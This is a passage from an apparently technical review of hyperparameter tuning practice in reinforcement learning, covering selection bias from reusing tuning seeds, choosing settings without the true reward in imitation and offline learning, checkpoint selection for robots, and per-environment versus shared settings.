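Random search looked better in a larger study, *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024). The study compared it with original PBT and two versions of SMAC, a model-based adaptive search, on up to 21 environments. Each procedure had a budget of 32 full runs. The SMAC versions had the best average, mainly because of their results with DQN. With PPO, no procedure was clearly better than the others, and with SAC, random search was about as good as SMAC. PBT came last overall, which is consistent with PB2's poor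 test results in Eimer and colleagues' study.

Becktepe and colleagues suggest that the adaptive procedures may have gained so little because similar settings sometimes score very differently. They trained each method with 256 settings per environment and ten seeds per setting, and in some cases scores changed abruptly between neighbouring settings. For DQN on Cart Pole, settings that nearly always failed lay right next to settings with high scores, so a search that learns from neighbouring trials would get little useful information. This qualifies Eimer and colleagues' finding that scores mostly change smoothly, which came from varying one hyperparameter at a time.

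Papers now combine several of these ideas. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with an expert on call, gave every method 30 TPE trials with 20 seeds each. Its own method had two extra hyperparameters to tune within the same 30 trials. After 300,000 of the million training steps, the search stopped any trial whose average fell below the median of the completed trials. Stopping trials early saves computing time, but it can discard settings that learn slowly and finish well, which disadvantages methods that work best with those settings.

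### Selection bias

Selection bias arises whenever the score used to pick a setting is also the score reported. Let μ_h be the true average score of setting h, and Ḡ_h the average over its tuning seeds. The highest observed average is at least as large as the observed average of any particular setting. Taking expectations on both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \bar G_h\big] \ge \max_h \mu_h$$

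so on average the winning score overstates even the best setting's true score.

To see by how much, suppose that H settings are all equally good, with true score μ. Seed noise is normal with standard deviation s, and each setting runs on n seeds. Each observed average then has a standard deviation of s/√n, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \bar G_h\big] = \mu + m_H\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where m_H is the expected largest of H draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 settings m_H is about 2.25, so with three seeds each the winner looks 2.25 s/√3, or 1.3 s, better than it is. If seeds typically move a score by 500 points, that is an improvement of 650 points from tuning hyperparameters that make no difference at all.

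| Equal settings tried | 1 seed each | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 50 | 2.2 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| 200 | 2.7 s | 1.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s |

For a fixed number of runs, using more seeds per setting reduces the bias but covers fewer settings. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* allowed up to 600 training runs per method. Those runs give a bias of about 0.46 s when spread over 30 equally good settings with 20 seeds each, but would give 1.6 s over 200 such settings with three seeds each.

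Real settings differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller because the winner is then more likely to deserve its place. If true scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of τ, also normally, the winner's expected overstatement is

$$m_H\,\frac{s^2/n}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2/n}}$$

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that τ was about equal to s among good settings. When τ equals s, the 1.3 s falls to 0.65 s.

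Picking the setting with the highest score overstates a method's performance, and this bias favours noisy methods. It grows in proportion to the noise when all settings are equally good, and faster when they differ. Suppose method C truly scores 3,300 with seed noise of 100, and method D truly scores 3,000 with seed noise of 500. After a search over 50 equally good settings with three seeds each, C's best setting will appear to score about 3,430 on average, and D's about 3,650. D looks better even though both methods had the same search budget. Trying more settings of one method increases its bias, so methods with many hyperparameters gain an advantage if researchers search them more widely.

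### What fresh seeds fix

The two-stage approach removes the bias from the winner's estimated score, because the new runs did not influence the choice. D's average would return to about 3,000. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tuned every method on four seeds and reported results from ten new ones. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* used 100 new seeds on three of its four tasks and 50 on the fourth.

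Re-testing the winning setting on fresh seeds cannot show whether the search missed a better one. Suppose 49 settings have a true score of 100 and one has a true score of 105, with a standard deviation of 10 across seeds. If the search runs each setting on three seeds, the best setting will have the highest average in only about one search in ten. In the other nine, the researcher will re-test a setting whose true score is 100, and even a hundred fresh seeds will only give a more precise estimate of that score.

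Patterson and colleagues measured this loss for DQN in their cross-environment benchmark. They ran every setting 250 times on a group of small control tasks and treated each setting's average as its true score. They then drew three runs per setting at random, picked the apparent winner and checked how far its true score fell below the best true score. The loss approached zero as they drew more runs per setting.

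Re-running several finalists, such as the five best settings from the search with 30 new seeds each, reduces the risk of picking the wrong one. Reporting the highest of the five new averages reintroduces a small bias, at most about 0.2 standard deviations of the seed noise, which a final set of runs for the chosen setting would remove. Ranking two settings correctly 95% of the time takes 22 seeds each if their true scores differ by half a standard deviation, and about 540 each if they differ by a tenth. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal settings usually matters little, but ranking two nearly equal methods takes just as many seeds.

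Patterson and colleagues propose a way to show how uncertain the choice of setting is with less computation. The researcher runs every setting about ten times, resamples each setting's runs with replacement, records the highest average, and repeats the resampling many times. The spread of the recorded scores shows how much the tuned score depends on chance. Their average is still too high, because each one is the maximum of several noisy averages. Scoring each resample's winner on the runs left out of that resample would avoid this problem.

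The bias nearly disappears with enough seeds. *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021) ran each setting 50 times, chose the best ones, and ran those another 50 times. In the example it shows, the error did not differ significantly between the two sets of runs. Fifty runs per setting are practical for its small prediction task, but not for most work on Atari.

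Selection bias of this kind can hardly explain the worst result in Eimer and colleagues' study. With 64 equally good settings and five seeds, the expected overstatement is about 1.05 times the seed noise, s. For this bias to produce random search's drop of nearly 7,000 points on Halfcheetah, s would have to be about 6,600, almost as large as the tuning score. Runs that sometimes collapse completely could produce that much noise, but the normal model would then describe them poorly.

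### Does selection bias change rankings?

If every method's score is inflated by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested this in supervised learning, where the equivalent mistake is to choose hyperparameters on the test data used for the final score. They trained 36,000 models on two image or signal tasks and three language tasks, with eight kinds of model per task. For each kind on each task, they ran 30 random searches of 30 settings, drawing new training, validation and test data for each search. From each search's 30 trained models, they picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared the two on the test data.

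Choosing on the test data inflated accuracy for all 40 combinations of model and task. The average gain ranged from 0.08 percentage points on the image task CIFAR-10 to 2.8 for one model on the language task RTE. In 35 of the 40 cases, it was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions. When every model had this advantage, the rankings hardly changed. The top model stayed the same on all five tasks, and the full order stayed the same on three. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.93.

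The results were very different when only one model was tuned on the test data. Fregonara and colleagues compared each model's test-tuned score with its rivals' validation-tuned scores, and 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. Eimer and colleagues also warn against the equivalent mistake in reinforcement learning, which is to report a new method's results on its tuning seeds and the baselines' results on fresh ones.

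The stable rankings are averages over 30 repetitions of the whole search, while most papers run the search only once. Within a single repetition, tuning on the test data reordered an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models, depending on the task. Variation between repetitions, without tuning on the test data, reordered 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. The CIFAR-10 result adds little evidence because those models differed so much in performance that even the unfair comparison barely changed their order. Fregonara and colleagues also used only random search, and they note that adaptive search could exploit the test data more.

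Their finding probably carries over to reinforcement-learning methods with similar seed noise, if each gets the same number of settings and seeds. But the noise often differs a great deal, and a search then inflates the noisier method's score more. On RTE, the noisiest of the eight models had a standard deviation 1.6 times that of the least noisy. In Henderson and colleagues' Hopper experiment, the standard error over five runs was 62 for PPO with the small network and 946 for ACKTR with a different one, 15 times as large. If a search had picked each of these from 50 equally good settings with that much noise, PPO's score would be about 140 points too high and ACKTR's about 2,100.

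Even unbiased scores may not be enough to rank methods that perform similarly. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment. Skipping the re-test adds further, avoidable error. In supervised learning, new test data may be hard to get, but in a simulator a new seed takes only one more run. After a search of 50 settings with three seeds each, re-running the winner on ten fresh seeds increases the number of runs by about 7%.

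### What a report must state

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how each method's setting was chosen. The essential items to report, listed below, come from a checklist by Eimer and colleagues and from the evidence above. They apply equally to the baselines and the new method.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Search space | Every hyperparameter varied, with its range and whether draws were uniform or log-uniform, and the values of those held fixed |
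| Procedure | Random, grid, adaptive or hand tuning, with the search's own settings and any rule for stopping trials early |
| Budget per method | Number of settings, seeds per setting and length of each run, including preliminary searches used to narrow the ranges |
| Selection rule | The score used to pick the winner, such as the mean final return, and how many finalists were re-run |
| Tuning seeds | Which seeds the search used, which seeds produced the reported scores, and whether the two sets overlap |
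| Source of defaults | Where each inherited value came from, on which environments, and after how much tuning |

Another item on the checklist is whether methods that share a hyperparameter used the same range for it, and if not, why. Identical ranges can be unfair, as AdamW and Lion show, so explaining the choice of ranges is often more useful than using the same range. Eimer and colleagues recommend retuning a baseline when it is unclear how its published settings were chosen.

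## Choosing settings for imitation and offline methods without the true reward

The searches described so far score each setting by running the trained policy and adding up its reward. Imitation learning is for tasks with no usable reward, and offline reinforcement learning is for tasks where running untested policies is risky or expensive, so people who use these methods often cannot run such a search. Researchers usually can because their benchmarks are simulators with a built-in reward, and many do choose settings by the true return.

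For example, *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated the policy ten times during training, with ten attempts per evaluation, and scored each setting by its highest average reward. This meant measuring the reward on 100 attempts per setting and using it to choose both the setting and when to stop training. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) sampled 1,000 settings per environment and picked hyperparameter values by their success rates, even for its imitation experiments.

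If every method in a comparison gets this help, the comparison may look fair. But the help is worth much more to a sensitive method. In the running example, a search of 20 trials that uses the true return gives method A an expected score of 79.0 and method B 85.9. A user without the reward has to pick one of the 20 policies some other way. Suppose that a stand-in for the reward finds the best policy with probability q, and otherwise the user in effect picks at random. The expected scores are then

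$$A:\ 70+9.0q \qquad\qquad B:\ 27.5+58.4q$$

Method B outscores method A only if q, the probability that the stand-in for the true reward works, is above 0.86. If the stand-in works half the time, A scores 74.5 and B scores 56.7, so B trails by about 18 points in use even though it won the published comparison by 7.

### Stand-ins for the reward in imitation learning

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, tested how well several stand-ins work:

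| Stand-in | What it measures | Requires running the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Mean squared difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states | No |
| State divergence | Distance between the states the agent visits and the states in the demonstrations | Yes |
| Random network distillation | How familiar the agent's states are to a network trained on the expert's states | Yes |
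| Imitation return | Total of the artificial reward that the imitation method itself constructs | Yes |

For state divergence they used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to match another.

The study covered behaviour cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, which rewards the agent for staying close to the demonstrated states and actions. It used nine simulated tasks, five in locomotion and four with a robot hand, such as opening a door. For each method and task, the researchers trained 500 agents, using 100 random settings for each of five seeds. They then simulated 100 practitioners, each of whom drew 25 of the settings, picked a policy using one of the stand-ins and received that policy's true return.

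When the simulated practitioners could choose settings using the true return, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Cloning clearly beat the expert on one hand task, which Hussenot and colleagues attribute to the selection procedure. Without the true return, all three methods scored much lower on the hand tasks. State divergence was the best substitute for the true return for every method. When the practitioners also used it to choose among the three methods, the resulting policies did about as well as the expert in both groups of tasks.

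Action error did worse, because it measures the agent's actions only in states the expert visited, not after the agent drifts away from them. It is also a poor basis for comparing methods, because cloning trains its network to reduce action error and so tends to have the lowest error even when another method performs better. Choosing the method by action error gave about the same return as using cloning alone.

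State divergence needs no reward, but it requires running every candidate policy, which may be impractical on a real robot. It is easy to calculate for joint angles and speeds, but camera images would first need to be converted into a suitable list of numbers.

### Settings carried over from another task

Another option is to tune on a similar task that does have a reward and reuse the winning setting. Hussenot and colleagues published the scores for every pair of their nine tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator. Averaging them gives:

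| Source of the setting | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, true return | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Another task in the same group | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| A task in the other group | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The order of the three methods reverses when their settings come from elsewhere instead of being tuned on the task itself, with adversarial imitation dropping from first to last. The effect can be larger on individual tasks. On the Ant locomotion task, adversarial imitation scored 1.03 with settings tuned on Ant and 0.12 with settings chosen on Hopper, while cloning fell only from 0.91 to 0.77.

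The averages combine two groups of tasks with different results. For transfers between locomotion tasks, PWIL still leads with 0.79, against 0.61 for cloning and 0.59 for adversarial imitation. Between the two groups, cloning did better in one direction, averaging 0.85 on the hand tasks with settings from locomotion but only 0.37 on the locomotion tasks with settings from the hand tasks (the paper's text has these two directions reversed).

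Tuning on several source tasks worked better than tuning on one. But even tuning on all the other tasks in a group gave worse results than choosing settings by state divergence on the target task.

### Estimating a policy's value from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning has recorded rewards, so a researcher can try to estimate what a policy would earn without running it. Fitted Q evaluation does this in three steps:

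1. Fix the policy π that needs a score.
2. Train a network Q on the recorded steps. For a step from state s to state s′ with action a and reward r, the network's output Q(s, a) should approach

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

3. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the recorded starting states s₀. The result is the estimated return.

The term π(s′) is the weak point. If the policy chooses an action that isn't in the recorded data, the network has to extrapolate its value, and no observed reward corrects an overestimate.

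Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. For each simulated control task, they trained 256 policies: 64 with cloning, 128 with CRR, which mainly copies the recorded actions that look valuable, and 64 with D4PG, which can choose any action its critic rates highly. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value.

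The critics learned during training overestimated returns on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst. Fitted Q evaluation reduced the error considerably. Among cloning policies and among CRR policies, the rank correlation between estimated and actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks (1 would mean identical order). The correlation remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks and across all three methods together.

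Fitted Q evaluation can be good enough to pick a setting for a method that stays close to the data but unreliable for deciding which method is best. A comparison that relied on it would tend to overrate the methods that stray furthest from the data.

Fitted Q-evaluation also has its own hyperparameters, including network size and learning rate. Paine and colleagues used one default setting, varied only the length of training, and left how to choose the rest as an open problem. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from this problem. It notes that the main alternative, importance sampling, avoids the extra network but has a variance that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) states that there is no reason to expect tuning the estimator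 to be easier than tuning the original method.

### Counting the policies tried online

Many users can run a few policies, just not hundreds. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, therefore proposed reporting a best-of-k score in which k is the number of trained policies that the user can try in the real environment. They applied it to published results from another group's benchmark. These are expected best returns on Hopper when the user picks the policies at random:

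| Method | 1 policy | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 | Settings searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1794 | 2179 | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| CQL | 1773 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2603 | 2832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1475 | 1996 | 2096 | 2316 | 2507 | – | 15 |
| CRR | 1013 | 1477 | 1545 | 1636 | – | – | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1318 | 1439 | 1691 | – | – | 12 |

Conventional reports give only each method's best result. By that measure CQL beats cloning by 30%, but CQL had 30 settings to choose from and cloning had three. A user who can try at most four policies does better with cloning, whose best setting scores 2179, compared with 2161 for the best of four from CQL. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four and eight policies.

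Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran their own experiments on energy management, stock trading and industrial control, with the same number of settings for every method. Cloning was again competitive when the user could try only a few policies. They also compared ways of choosing which policies to try, including fitted Q evaluation and action error. None was best everywhere, and their ranking changed with the number of policies allowed. Picking at random was sometimes as good as any of them.

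Their calculation assumes that trying a policy reveals its true average return. In their experiments, they averaged each policy's return over 100 episodes, so trying four policies would take 400 episodes. Someone testing on real equipment may be able to run far fewer.

### Counting single episodes

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) counts episodes instead of policies. It also defines a method as an algorithm together with one range for each hyperparameter, the same for every dataset. Otherwise researchers can adjust the ranges to each dataset and in effect test a different method each time.

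Their procedure first collects scores and then simulates many users with limited access to the environment:

1. Draw 20 settings at random from the method's ranges and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and record each episode's return.
3. Draw 8 of the 20 policies to represent what one user has trained.
4. Let a bandit algorithm test these 8, one episode at a time. It always tests the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the average return so far plus an allowance that shrinks as the policy gets more episodes.
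5. After each episode, note which policy looks best and record its true average return.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 500 simulated users and average the results for each number of episodes.

The simulated users use the returns recorded in step 2, so the simulation needs no further training. It produces a curve from almost no testing to nearly unlimited testing, the condition most earlier papers reported.

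At first, more testing can make the chosen policy worse. Suppose one policy always scores 70, and three erratic ones score 100 half the time and 20 otherwise, for an average of 60. A user who picks one policy at random gets 62.5 on average. A user who runs all four once and keeps the top scorer gets the steady policy only if all three erratic ones score 20, a one in eight chance, and so averages 61.25. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor policies" among those that the method ReBRAC produced on Hopper data, and these policies explain dips in several of the curves. A method whose settings include many erratic policies therefore needs more test episodes before a user can reliably pick a good one.

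Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all nine. ReBRAC had the top score for at least one number of episodes on five datasets, and IQL did on four. The three model-based methods, which learn a simulation of the environment and train the policy partly inside it, did much worse than their reputation suggests. On the six non-locomotion datasets, none of them ranked above sixth or beat cloning at any number of episodes. In a separate check on one HalfCheetah dataset, however, the model-based method MOPO scored 72.8, ahead of ReBRAC at 65.6 and cloning at 42.5.

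The papers that introduced these three methods had tested them only on locomotion, and Jackson and colleagues drew the settings from the ranges in those papers. The poor results may therefore partly reflect ranges that suit locomotion. A user who followed the published advice would still get these results.

They also built a new method, TD3-AWR, by combining parts of ReBRAC and IQL. It beat ReBRAC at every number of episodes on six of the nine datasets and lost at every number on one. They had the idea after seeing ReBRAC's and IQL's results on the same nine datasets, so a test on new datasets would be stronger evidence. Their confidence intervals reflect only variation among the simulated users, who all draw from the same 20 policies, so another 20 training runs could shift a curve by more than its interval suggests.

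### Choosing checkpoints for real robots

In robot imitation learning, researchers often have to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training. Measuring one checkpoint properly takes dozens of attempts on a real robot, and someone has to reset the objects after each. Researchers usually rely instead on validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations.

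*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss performed 50% to 100% worse than the best checkpoint. Cowling tested whether current policies have the same problem, using a low-cost arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The study compared 82 checkpoints from four types of policy in 930 real attempts. It measured action error as well as validation loss, because the losses of different policy types are not on a common scale.

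Within each type, policies trained on more demonstrations had lower action error and succeeded more often. But among policies trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not predict which would do better. The second result is more relevant to hyperparameter search, which normally keeps the demonstrations fixed, although Cowling varied the seed rather than the setting.

Across policy types, ranking by action error nearly reversed the ranking by success rate. One version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. Demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moves the arm. Part of the reversal arose because error was measured over different numbers of future steps for different types, but SmolVLA and π0.5 used the same number. With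 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Among attempts in which the arm started moving, their success rates were 71% and 73%.

Validation loss can also be a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, it was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every amount of data and then rose two- to fivefold, so choosing by loss would always have kept the least trained policy. Meanwhile, the error of the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. These results come from one task and one robot arm, so the size of the effects may differ elsewhere.

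Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, propose a replacement that still uses only recorded demonstrations. At each step it compares the policy's predicted action with the recorded one. If δ is the difference between them and η is how much successful demonstrations differ from one another in similar situations, the action scores

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\max\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{\eta}-1,\,0\right)\right)$$

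Deviations within the normal range cost nothing, and one twice as large as η scores 0.37. RACE calculates w separately for each part of the action, such as movement and rotation, and combines the results into a score p for the step. It then averages the running product over the T steps of the demonstration:

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_1p_2\cdots p_t$$

An early mistake therefore lowers the score of every later step. Suppose a policy scores 1 on nine of ten steps and 0.1 on the third. Its plain average is 0.91, but its RACE score is 0.28. The lower score reflects the risk that a robot that goes badly wrong at the third step might never reach the situations in the rest of the demonstration.

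Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run:

| Measure | Ranked the best checkpoint first | Ranked it in the top three | Rank correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 44% | 75% | 0.83 |
| Validation loss | 31% | 59% | 0.52 |
| Off-manifold norm | 25% | 54% | 0.60 |
| Mean squared action error | 0% | 8% | −0.22 |
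| Random guess | 8% | 25% | 0 |

Off-manifold norm measures how far an action lies outside the range of expert actions in similar states. The uncertainty is large enough that the intervals for RACE and validation loss overlap in every column. RACE's advantage over validation loss is clearer when the recordings come from another policy with added noise instead of from people. In that case, the correlation was 0.78 for RACE and −0.47 for validation loss. RACE also agreed with actual success better than the other measures did in 1,800 attempts on a real robot arm, which covered two types of policy and three tasks for each.

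RACE has settings too, such as how many similar situations it uses to calculate η. In their main results, Kim and colleagues chose these separately for each task. With the same settings for every task, the average correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.69, still well above off-manifold norm's average of 0.48 on the same tests. The 0.69 is the better guide for a new task, because nobody has yet measured the success rates needed to tune RACE there.

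The experiments ranked checkpoints from the same training run, so they don't show whether RACE can rank different methods. RACE also relies on recordings of successful runs, so it would probably miss policies like Cowling's that never start moving. Kim and colleagues recommend using it to shortlist checkpoints and say that the chosen ones still need real trials. At 30 attempts per checkpoint, testing the top three instead of all ten reduces the attempts per task from 300 to 90.

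## Tuning for each environment or using one setting for all

Most benchmarks contain several environments. A researcher can pick a method's best setting for each environment (per-environment tuning) or require the method to use the same setting in all of them (a shared setting). These two practices can rank methods differently even when they use the same trials.

Suppose that there are two environments, that method M has three possible settings and its rival N has one, and that the seed makes no difference:

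| Method and setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, first setting | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| M, second setting | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| M, third setting | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| N | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

With per-environment tuning, M uses its first setting in environment 1 and its second in environment 2, and wins 0.95 to 0.8. With a shared setting, M does best with its third and loses 0.7 to 0.8. The third setting is not the best in either environment, so a researcher who looked for a shared setting only among the per-environment winners would miss it.

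Some researchers tune on one group of environments and test on another. If M is tuned only on environment 1, it scores 0.2 on environment 2, and the reverse gives 0.3. M then averages 0.25, while N still scores 0.8.

Per-environment tuning suits someone who has one task and a fast simulator. A shared setting matters more to someone with many tasks, or with tasks that nobody can specify in advance. An agent that has to keep learning new tasks on its own cannot stop to search for new settings each time. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that, in automated parking, the PPO settings that solved perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking but failed at parallel parking, which needed different learning rates, larger batches and longer training.

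### Measuring the gain from per-environment tuning

Adkins and colleagues define a method's sensitivity as the difference between its scores under the two practices. Let Γ(e, h) be the score of setting h in environment e, and |E| the number of environments. Then

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term is the score with per-environment tuning, and the second is the score with the best shared setting. In the example, Φ is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 for M and 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 for N. Φ can never be negative, because the shared setting is always among the options when tuning for each environment.

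To put environments on a common scale, they take the average return over the whole of training, p̂, and rescale it using the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores observed in that environment:

$$\Gamma(e,h)=\frac{\hat p(e,h)-p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e)-p_5(e)}$$

Φ does not capture every way a method can be hard to tune. Method B in the running example fails with nine settings in ten, but its Φ would be zero if the same tenth of its settings worked in every environment. Conversely, Patterson and colleagues found that DQN tolerated a range of learning rates on both Cart Pole and Puddle World, a small navigation task, but the two ranges hardly overlapped.

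The result also depends on which settings the researcher tried. If M's search had included a fourth setting that scored 0.9 and 0.85, M's tuned score would still be 0.95, but its shared-setting score would rise to 0.875. M's Φ would fall to 0.075, and M would beat N under both practices.

Too few seeds make Φ look larger than it is. The shared-setting score averages over more runs, so lucky seeds inflate it less than they inflate the per-environment score. With 50 equally good settings, five environments, three seeds per setting in each environment, and seed noise s on the common scale, the per-environment score comes out about 1.3 s too high and the shared-setting score about 0.6 s too high. Φ then appears to be about 0.7 s when its true value is zero.

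### The performance-sensitivity plane

Adkins and colleagues plot each method's Φ on the horizontal axis and its per-environment tuned score on the vertical axis, with a reference method at the centre. A method's score with one shared setting is its tuned score minus Φ. Methods above the line of slope 1 through the centre therefore score higher than the reference with a shared setting, and methods below it score lower.

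| Region | Tuned score | Φ | Shared-setting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| 2 | Higher | Higher, by less than the score | Higher |
| 3 | Lower | Lower, by more than the score | Higher |
| 4 | Higher | Higher, by more than the score | Lower |
| 5 | Lower | Higher | Lower |

With N as the reference, M falls in Region 4. M scores 0.15 higher than N when both are tuned for each environment, but its Φ is 0.25 higher, so it scores 0.10 lower when each method uses one setting for all environments. Any method in Region 4 beats the reference with per-environment tuning but loses to it with a shared setting.

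### The experiment with PPO

Adkins and colleagues used the plane to study normalisation techniques, which rescale the quantities PPO learns from. Many researchers expected normalisation to make PPO easier to tune, because rewards differ greatly in size between environments.

They compared plain PPO with six normalised variants on five simulated robots in Brax (Ant, Halfcheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d). They varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy network and the critic, the weight of the entropy bonus, and λ, which sets how much PPO relies on rewards received instead of the critic's estimates. Five values of each gave 625 settings. With 200 runs per setting, the experiment took over 4.3 million runs and about four and a half years of GPU time. With so many runs, lucky seeds can add little to Φ.

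| Variant | Tuned score | Φ | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages standardised within each batch | Higher | Higher, by less | 2 |
| Advantages divided by a percentile range | Higher | Higher, by more | 4 |
| The same, with a lower limit on the divisor | Higher | Higher, by more | 4 |
| Value targets compressed | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher | 5 |
| Observations normalised (two variants) | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower | Unclear |

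The advantage is an estimate of how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. All three ways of normalising it raised both the tuned score and Φ. No variant raised the score while lowering Φ. By the point estimates, the two Region 4 variants beat plain PPO with per-environment tuning and lose to it with a shared setting, so they are real cases of the reversal in the example.

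Adkins and colleagues stress that these results apply only to the five environments tested. They repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different environment each time, and the variants mostly stayed in the same regions. But all five tasks involve moving a simulated body, and rewards may not differ enough between them to show the benefit of compressing value targets.

Someone could also make a method look insensitive by adding easy environments in which every setting does well, and rescaling the scores only partly counteracts this. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found, for example, that performance on InvertedPendulum stayed stable over most hyperparameter ranges, while performance on HalfCheetah varied strongly. A different grid or rescaling method could also change Φ.

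The researchers' handling of diverged runs also favours methods that sometimes diverge. They dropped a setting only if more than 10% of its runs diverged, and otherwise averaged the remaining runs. A setting that diverges one time in twelve therefore gets the same score as one that never does, if their other runs are equally good.

### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two methods can have the same Φ even though one needs only a new learning rate in each environment and the other needs new values for a dozen interacting hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must change between environments to reach 95% of the fully tuned score while the others keep their values from the best shared setting.

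For M, 95% of the tuned score is 0.9025. Using the third setting in either environment brings the average down to 0.85 or less, so reaching 0.9025 requires the first setting in environment 1 and the second in environment 2. M's effective dimensionality is 1 if the three settings differ only in learning rate and 4 if they differ in four hyperparameters, but Φ is 0.25 in both cases.

In the PPO experiment, some variants gained little from tuning more than the three most useful hyperparameters, while others kept improving almost in proportion to the number tuned. If only one hyperparameter could be tuned per environment, the best choice was λ for plain PPO and the critic's learning rate for both variants that divide by a percentile range. The ranking of the methods could also change with the number tuned, so a comparison that tunes two hyperparameters per environment may rank them differently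 from one that tunes four.

The hyperparameters most worth tuning can also differ between tasks, as Eimer and colleagues found for PPO. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which also tested how well defaults transfer, found that the hyperparameters most worth tuning often differed between datasets.

### The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark

Patterson and colleagues turned the shared-setting practice into a standard procedure:

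1. Run every setting of every method a few times in every environment.
2. Convert each score into the fraction of all runs in that environment, across all methods and settings, that scored lower.
3. For each method, average the converted scores over the environments and pick the setting with the highest average.
4. Run that one setting many more times in every environment, for example 100 times, and report the new scores.

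The conversion in step 2 stops an environment with large rewards from dominating the average. It also makes each score depend on the other methods in the comparison, so adding a weak method raises the scores of the others.

The researchers tested the procedure on six small control tasks with four methods. Two used neural networks: DQN and DeepQ, a variant of DQN that uses a squared error instead of a clipped one. The other two, QLearning and ESARSA, used simpler fixed features. DQN and DeepQ had 48 hyperparameter settings each, and QLearning and ESARSA had 72 each. The researchers ran each setting 250 times in each environment. They then drew small samples from those runs to simulate 10,000 papers, and checked each simulated paper's ranking against the full data.

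The four methods came out in the same order under both practices: ESARSA, QLearning, DeepQ, DQN. However, DeepQ looked dependable on all six tasks when tuned for each environment, but did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander with its best shared setting.

The simulated papers also showed how often per-environment tuning leads to a wrong ranking. The table gives the chance of putting the four methods in the wrong order on each task:

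| Task | 3 runs per setting | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cart Pole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
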